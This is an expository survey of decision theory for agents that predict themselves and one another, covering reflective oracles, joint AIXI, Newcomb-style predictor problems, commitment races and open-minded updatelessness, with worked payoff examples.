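The failure also doesn't show that joint AIXI would go wrong when it chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary because the agent's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which left them with no useful guarantee about those choices. But joint AIXI might never choose the sequences that cause the failure, none of which is computable. In the echo environment, the best policy is to output 1 every time. A history of all ones is easy to compute, so an agent that settled on this policy would learn to predict its rewards. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would settle on it.

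### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's trouble begins because its hypotheses can't describe everything it can do. Giving the hypotheses more power, for example with a halting oracle (an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop), doesn't help. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) explain in *Reflective Oracles* that a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs with the same oracle.

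One example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If both could predict correctly, the first would match the second's choice and the second would choose the opposite of the first's, which is impossible. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes.

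A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer would produce one. It works as follows:

1. Every program can toss coins and consult the same oracle.
2. A query names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. That program may itself consult the oracle.
3. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, both answers are acceptable and the oracle may choose between them at random.

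A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If y were below ½, this probability would be above ½, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making y equal to 1. If y were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, making y equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so y must be ½. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the only case where the oracle may randomise.

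Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all programs at once. An agent with two possible acts can use it to decide with a single query. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability above ½ if the second act has the higher expected utility, and below ½ if the first does. It then queries the oracle about that program and takes the act the answer indicates. The description may refer to other agents that make their own queries, but no agent has to run another from start to finish, so there is no endless regress. In matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time.

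*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, uses a reflective oracle to define a new version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with the oracle can compute, including those that contain agents of its own kind. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because researchers have found a better way to approximate it than they have for the original.

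### Learning with a shared oracle

With a reflective oracle, a predictor learns the echo even if an adversary tries to prevent it. Kusum (2026) proves this in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* for a predictor that mixes all the hypotheses the oracle makes computable. The proof uses a hybrid hypothesis, which follows the echo rule for the rewards and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the actions. The oracle makes those forecasts computable, so the hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses. The hybrid does as well as the predictor on the actions and never errs on the rewards. The predictor's total loss can exceed that of any of its hypotheses by only a limited amount, so its errors about the rewards must die out. If the limit were 100 bits, the predictor could give the correct reward a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence. The argument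 fails for joint AIXI because joint AIXI's forecasts are too hard to compute for the hybrid to be among its hypotheses.

Kusum has similar results for rules that involve chance and for rules that give only a range for each probability. The latter are partial hypotheses like those of infra-Bayesian agents. All these results concern forecasts along the history that actually occurs. They don't give an agent sensible expectations about acts it never takes, and in the 5-and-10 problem the agent is misled by its expectations about such an act.

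A Bayesian agent is sure to learn how others behave only if it gave their actual behaviour some probability from the start, which game theorists call having a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the others are learning too. The best response to a given list of strategies may not be on the list, and adding it changes what everyone believes, which changes the best responses again. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve this problem by using the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. That set already contains a best response to any reasonable beliefs about it. They prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose rules they know. Players who don't know the rules can still get there by repeatedly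 picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting on it for a while.

### Equal power and Newcomb's predictor

In agent simulates predictor (ASP), the predictor must predict the result of reasoning it is too weak to follow. With a shared reflective oracle, the predictor can learn the agent's probability of one-boxing however long the agent thinks, even if the agent begins by asking the oracle about the predictor. An agent that asks and then takes one box whatever the answer will get $1,000,000, even if its reasoning is complex.

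Equal power also determines what happens to an agent that tries to do the opposite of the prediction. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the oracle answers that the agent's chance of one-boxing is above ½. The agent asks whether the chance of a full box is above ½, takes both boxes if the answer is yes, and takes one if it is no. The only consistent outcome is for the oracle to answer both questions at random, with even odds. The agent then earns ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500 on average. Asking again doesn't help, because the oracle randomises each answer separately, so the agent learns only the chance that the box is full. In ASP, the same policy could earn $1,001,000 if the predictor filled the box whenever it couldn't decide.

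The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues define follow causal decision theory (CDT), so they still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though their world models include them. The predictor foresees this, and they leave with $1,000.

The asymmetry returns if the two sides have oracles of different strengths. LaVictoire had already modelled ASP with limits on the length of proofs, in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the limits. One side has a halting oracle, which it can use to check whether a statement has a proof in set theory. The other has a second-level oracle, which can also answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle. This side can therefore find out what follows from arithmetic together with every true statement of the form "all numbers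 pass this test", where a program can carry out the test on any given number.

| Who has the second-level oracle | What the agent does | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor | Relies on the predictor being right, and takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| The agent | Works out the prediction, and takes both boxes | $1,000 |

Both oracles answer instantly, so neither side runs out of time. The agent in the second row still loses the million because it can determine what the predictor will do and then treats that as fixed.

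### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) replaces CDT with a form of EDT. Its "embedded Bayesian agents" have hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis specifies how the agent itself will act as well as how everything else will respond. The agent updates on its own actions as well as on what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it. When the universes are deterministic, conditioning on an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else, so the agent acts as if it were deciding which universe it lives in.

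This can lead similar agents to cooperate. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for a lone defector against 0 for the other player), suppose the agent starts with these probabilities:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 1.8. Defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. An agent that kept separate beliefs about itself and the other player would expect the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it did. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2, so this agent would defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent whose initial beliefs are separate in this way behaves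 exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so the difference in behavior comes entirely from the prior.

The strength of the link is the amount of information the agent's policy carries about its environment, which is 0.53 bits in this example. A theorem shows that a prior favouring short programs always produces some link of this kind, because a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents. But a positive link may not be enough for cooperation. In this game the agent cooperates only if it expects the other player to match its choice more than 75% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.19 bits. The theorem doesn't guarantee a link that strong with any particular opponent.

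Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent gives some weight from the start to the actual universe, including the agent itself, its predictions converge on the truth with probability one. They construct sets of hypotheses that meet this condition, using either a reflective oracle or a new device, a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query. One version of the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on its prediction of its own behaviour after that. Under further assumptions, it comes to act like an agent that plans its entire future.

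When these agents play a repeated game, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This allows twins to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. Two twins who always defect might each expect cooperation to be met with defection, and they would never observe anything to contradict this. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to show that agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities.

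Like other EDT agents, they would also pay the sender of the termite letter if they understood how she works.

### What unlimited computing power leaves out

None of these proposals provides a bounded agent that is updateless about mathematics. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents, joint AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents all choose using their current beliefs. They refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, even when Omega tosses an ordinary coin, unless they think they might be Omega's simulation. Meulemans and colleagues mention functional decision theory and a form of EDT that conditions on whole policies, but set both aside as hard to formalise in their setting.

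Choosing a whole policy in advance would handle the coin but not a digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents with reflective oracles have unlimited computing power and so know everything that follows from their beliefs. If one of their hypotheses is that Omega looks up a certain digit of pi, that hypothesis already determines which parity Omega will find, so the agent never considered both parities possible. One could add hypotheses in which Omega reads the digit from some other number, but the agent would then be uncertain about which program Omega runs, not about pi. Garrabrant's universal inductors had the same limitation.

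A bounded agent can be uncertain about the digit, but it can't compare all its policies. If it chooses between two acts after ten yes-or-no observations, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic policies, a number with 309 digits.

A bounded agent also can't have a reflective oracle, only an approximation to one, and an approximation that stops after a fixed number of steps is an ordinary calculation. An agent with more computing time than the predictor could repeat the predictor's calculation, which recreates the Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) problem.

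## Two agents that predict each other

In agent simulates predictor (ASP), the agent works out the predictor's prediction and loses the million by responding to it, but the predictor gains nothing from that loss. When two agents compete for the same money, one can profit from the other's ability to predict.

### The number game

Vladimir Slepnev's number game, the stupid winner paradox described earlier, is a simple case. Two players each write down how many whole dollars they want, from 0 to 10, and both get nothing if the total is more than 10. In the version Soares and Fallenstein discuss, one player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human.

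If the human writes m, the agent's best reply is 10 − m, so the human can safely write any number up to 9. If the human wrote 10, the agent would get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to avoid a clash. The human therefore writes 9 and leaves the agent $1. To do this, the human only needs to know that the agent predicts well and then does whatever pays best, not how it works. Soares and Fallenstein say the human has a kind of "epistemic high ground", and find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by predicting better.

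The prediction doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose the agent foresees the human's number with probability p and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 earns the human an average of $9 × p, and writing 5 earns $5 either way, so 9 is the better choice if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015) describes a smaller version in which the numbers run from 0 to 3 and the choice is really between 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns $1 for certain. Writing 2 earns $2 if the other player foresees it and writes 1, so 2 is better if that is more likely than not.

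Commenters on that post disagreed about whether the human has made a commitment, since the human only chooses a number. One argued that being predictable has the same effect as a binding promise, because the other player no longer has to consider that the human might write a lower number. Another compared the human to a player who shows their number and leaves the room before the other has chosen.

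The human reasons much as the weak predictor does in ASP. Both know that the stronger party will calculate what they did and then choose its best response, so neither needs to follow the stronger party's calculations. A logically updateless agent could avoid this by deciding, before it simulates the human, to write 5 whatever the simulation shows. A human who foresaw that would write 5 too, and the agent would get $5 instead of $1.

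But writing 5 is a riskier policy than one-boxing in ASP. Let h be the probability that the human foresees the agent's policy, and suppose that a human who doesn't foresee it writes 9. Writing 5 is then worth $5 × h and giving way is worth $1, so writing 5 is better only if h is above 20%. In ASP, the corresponding threshold is 0.1%.

### Commitment races

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmail case in which an agent does better by refusing to pay. A researcher can read the source code of an agent that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will do so only if the agent is almost sure to pay. A CDT agent pays once the virus is released, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that chooses its policy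 in advance refuses to pay, so the researcher does not release the virus.

The refusal works because the researcher responds to the agent's policy. If the researcher had already decided to release the virus whatever the agent did, refusing would cost the agent an extra $50 million. Each side therefore wants the other to respond to its policy.

Suppose that in Chicken, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, and each driver loses 10 points in a crash. Before they meet, each driver can commit to driving straight or can wait. If only one commits, the other swerves. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each loses 0.5 points on average.

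| | Other driver waits | Other driver commits |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | −0.5 | −1 |
| You commit | 0 | −10 |

Let r be the probability that the other driver commits. The expected payoff is −10r for committing and −0.5 − 0.5r for waiting, so committing is better if r is below 1/19, or about 5%. If each driver thinks the other has a 2% chance of committing, both commit and each loses 10. Each would have lost 0.5 if both had waited.

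The crash happens because both drivers have wrong beliefs. If each committed with probability 1/19 and both knew it, neither would have a reason to change, and they would crash only once in 361 games on average. But drivers who commit before learning about each other have little chance to correct their estimates.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the general difficulty as a race in which agents have a reason to commit as early as possible, because others who learn of a commitment will adapt to it. Each agent does better by committing first, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more before committing. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so a race also gives agents a reason to become updateless early. An agent that chooses its policy early risks relying on poor beliefs even when it has no rivals, and rivals give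 it a reason to choose even earlier.

An agent moves "first" here if it commits while knowing less about the other agent, regardless of which one acts earlier in time, and it can learn about the other just by thinking. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the researcher steals the agent's original source code, and the agent can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent assumes it can no longer affect how the researcher reads the old code. If it is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it would spend up to $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. An agent that saw the researcher as working through the same reasoning would rewrite itself to refuse, and the researcher would foresee this from the old code.

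Even agents that want only a fair deal can make incompatible commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10 and Ben has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $6.25 out of a possible $10 and Ben $3.75 out of a possible $6, which is 62.5% for each. If Ann insists on her Kalai–Smorodinsky share and Ben on his Nash share, their demands add up to $11.25.

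One could object that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo replies that a program can bind itself permanently by changing its own code, that others may find its commitments easier to believe, and that it might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo adds that they had resolved to be updateless from then on when they first heard of the idea, years earlier, and were now glad they had been unable to make the resolution binding.

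### What an agent loses by looking first

Martín Soto's 2024 argument about what to update on is mostly about bargaining. Information is valuable because it lets an agent choose an act that suits its situation. But if other agents know that its choice depends on something they control, they can use that to influence what it does. A driver who always looks first, and swerves if the other car is going straight, will never crash, but anyone who foresees this will go straight and make the driver swerve.

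*Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives a numerical example of this choice. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability c that the other driver is "crazy" and will go straight whatever she does. Otherwise, she expects the driver to foresee her policy and respond to it in the best way. If her policy is always to go straight, ordinary drivers swerve and she crashes only into crazy ones, so she loses 10c on average. If her policy is to look first, both kinds of driver go straight and she loses 1. She should therefore always go straight if c is below 10%.

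Suppose the other driver, Bob, reasons the same way. If Alice puts c at 5% and Bob puts it at 20%, she goes straight, he swerves and they avoid a crash. If both put it at 5%, they crash. Each followed the policy that was best by their own prior, but wrongly expected the other to swerve.

Soto concludes that no single rule for when to let actions depend on new information works for all agents, whatever their beliefs. More evidence might make the agents' beliefs converge, but they have to decide how to use it before they have it. Soto therefore sees no good reason to expect most superintelligent agents to coordinate, and thinks it less than 50% likely that most would even settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

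Greater intelligence may not make bargaining much easier. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a player improves, but beating a copy of oneself does not, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like the second task. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves.

Soto also compares updateless agents to gamblers who always make the bet with the highest expected winnings. Such a gambler may repeatedly stake everything and is likely to end up with nothing, while one who limits the stakes survives. Agents that respond to others may likewise outlast agents that stake everything on their prior. But responsive agents may also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them, and Soto leaves open which effect is stronger.

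Waiting to learn more can also rule out good agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share uncertainty. For example, suppose one of two parties will end up with all of some resource, each is equally likely to get it, and each would rather have half for certain than take that gamble. Both will agree now to split it equally, but once they know who has it, the winner has no reason to share.

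Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, and this applies here too. In the number game, an updateless player can learn that the human has written 9 and still write 5. Yudkowsky adds that learning something should hurt an agent only if somebody else is punishing it for learning it, and that the punisher should lose something by doing so. But the player still has to decide beforehand, using its prior, whether to write 5 if the human writes 9.

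### Agreeing on fair shares

One commenter on Soto's post suggested that updateless agents could choose a joint policy instead of each choosing its own. They would compare possible pairs of policies by a shared standard of fairness, and each would carry out its part of the best pair. If one of them had already committed to taking more than its fair share, the other could resist just often enough to make that unprofitable.

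In the number game, an agent that regards $5 each as fair could respond to a 9 by writing 1 slightly less than five times out of nine, and 5 otherwise. Writing 9 would then earn the human slightly less than $5 on average, so a human who foresaw this would do better by writing 5. If the human writes 9 anyway, the agent gets about 55 cents on average instead of the $1 it would get by always writing 1. In Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight does worse than one who waits if the other driver goes straight more than 5% of the time.

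This also limits the damage when the two sides disagree about fairness. If Ann demands $6.25 and Ben thinks she deserves $5, he can accept slightly less than 80% of the time. She then gains nothing by demanding more than $5, but they still usually reach a deal.

Soto shares some of the intuition behind this proposal but doubts that it solves the problem. The other agent may have its own standard of fairness and may commit to punishing anyone whose standard is too different. An agent can also reverse the argument. If seeing that you will resist high demands is supposed to make me lower mine, then seeing that I will insist on a high demand could just as well make you stop resisting.

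In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that agents are not really under time pressure, because each needs to commit only before it looks at the other's commitment. An agent can therefore take its time and choose a demand close to a fair share. The post adds a rule to keep small clashes from becoming disasters.

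Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x, then

x = 49 − ½ × (51 − x),

which gives x = 47. They lose 6% of the pie between them because their claims overlapped by 2%. The second part of the rule matters because without it, a side could claim 70% at no risk. It would sometimes meet someone who asked for only 30%, and otherwise it would still get 49%. The same rule is much harsher on larger clashes, however. If both sides claimed 60% and allowed each other 40%, they would end up with 20% each.

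Three days after expressing some doubts, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give way to anyone who locked in an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The exception would improve its results against these opponents without encouraging them, since they didn't know about it. But agents who didn't know about the exception would then benefit from locking in an ultimatum, and the race could start again. The author also came to think an agent might find it hard to avoid imagining the other side accurately before committing. The rule for limiting damage doesn't depend on either assumption, and the author still thought it might work.

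A commenter on that post offered another reason not to give way. An agent that turns itself into something that can't negotiate, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it, could still negotiate when it decided to make the change. Refusing the ultimatum can deter that decision, even though it has no effect on the rock. If many unfair agents turned themselves into such rocks, others would start to refuse rocks in general. This deterrence works only if the agent could foresee the refusal before it changed. The post's author at first thought a much simpler mind could not do this, but later conceded that it might if the refusal came from reasoning simple enough for it to imagine.

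Other proposals change the kinds of commitment agents can make. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies agents that each propose an action, see everyone's proposals and then decide whether to commit. The proposals are binding only if every agent commits, so two drivers can't lock themselves into a crash by making separate commitments. But if any agent declines, they all act without restriction, and an agent could still hold out for proposals that favour it.

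*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) surveys work on agents that can read or simulate each other's programs. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. The survey also covers "safe Pareto improvements", which are restrictions on commitments that guarantee no party ends up worse off. In Chicken, for example, the drivers might fit bumpers that reduce the harm of a crash from 10 to 2, but agree to drive as if it were still 10. If they took the lower harm into account, they would commit more readily, because committing would be worthwhile whenever r was below a third instead of a nineteenth.

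### Changing the prior later

An agent that has to commit early may do so before it has thought of some important possibilities. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed open-minded updatelessness for this situation in 2023. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start, with that possibility included. It then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, as far as its past actions allow.

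Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that some drivers are crazy. She adopts a policy of always going straight, because she expects every driver to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the other car going straight, and the possibility of crazy drivers occurs to her. A closed-minded agent would keep to the policy and crash. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers before the game began. If that probability is 50%, always going straight has an expected loss of 5 and looking first has a loss of 1, so she swerves.

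This is different from updating on what she sees. If she decides that her original probability for crazy drivers should have been 5%, she keeps going straight even though the other car is coming towards her. An agent that updated on seeing the car would swerve in both cases. Open-mindedness therefore preserves some of the bargaining power of an updateless agent.

By being open-minded, Alice gives up some protection against exploitation. An ordinary driver may go straight because they foresee that this will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made that driver swerve and lost nothing. Against a driver who is actually crazy, the open-minded Alice loses 9 less than the closed-minded one.

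Macé and colleagues consider a second version in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would make exploitation possible. This Alice never swerves, so by her revised prior of 50% she has an expected loss of 5, when she could have limited it to 1. In general, no agent can both always be safe from this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept some exploitation.

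A commenter on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* suggested that Alice could set aside some probability from the start for all her specific hypotheses being wrong. This might stop her from making a rash commitment, but once she had thought of crazy drivers, she would still have to choose between her old prior and a new one.

An agent may also revise its prior after thinking more about how to choose one. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who originally made the proposal says it was meant to include this. Demski's post discusses an idea from Garrabrant and Diffractor, in which the prior results from a bargain among the agent's hypotheses. A hypothesis such as Lizard World, which demands a great deal of the agent on Earth, might then get little weight. Demski has not worked this out in detail, and it would require choosing between bargaining solutions, which is what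 Ann and Ben disagree about.

Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness helps identify which partial commitments are sensible but doesn't remove the trade-off. An open-minded agent may also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest it might stop to save computation, or because it expects to acquire beliefs it doesn't now endorse. It might also stop because others can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which makes the policy a more effective commitment. If Alice is open-minded and expects to meet drivers who predict her well, she therefore has a reason to fix her policy beforehand, even though she may not yet have thought of the crazy ones.
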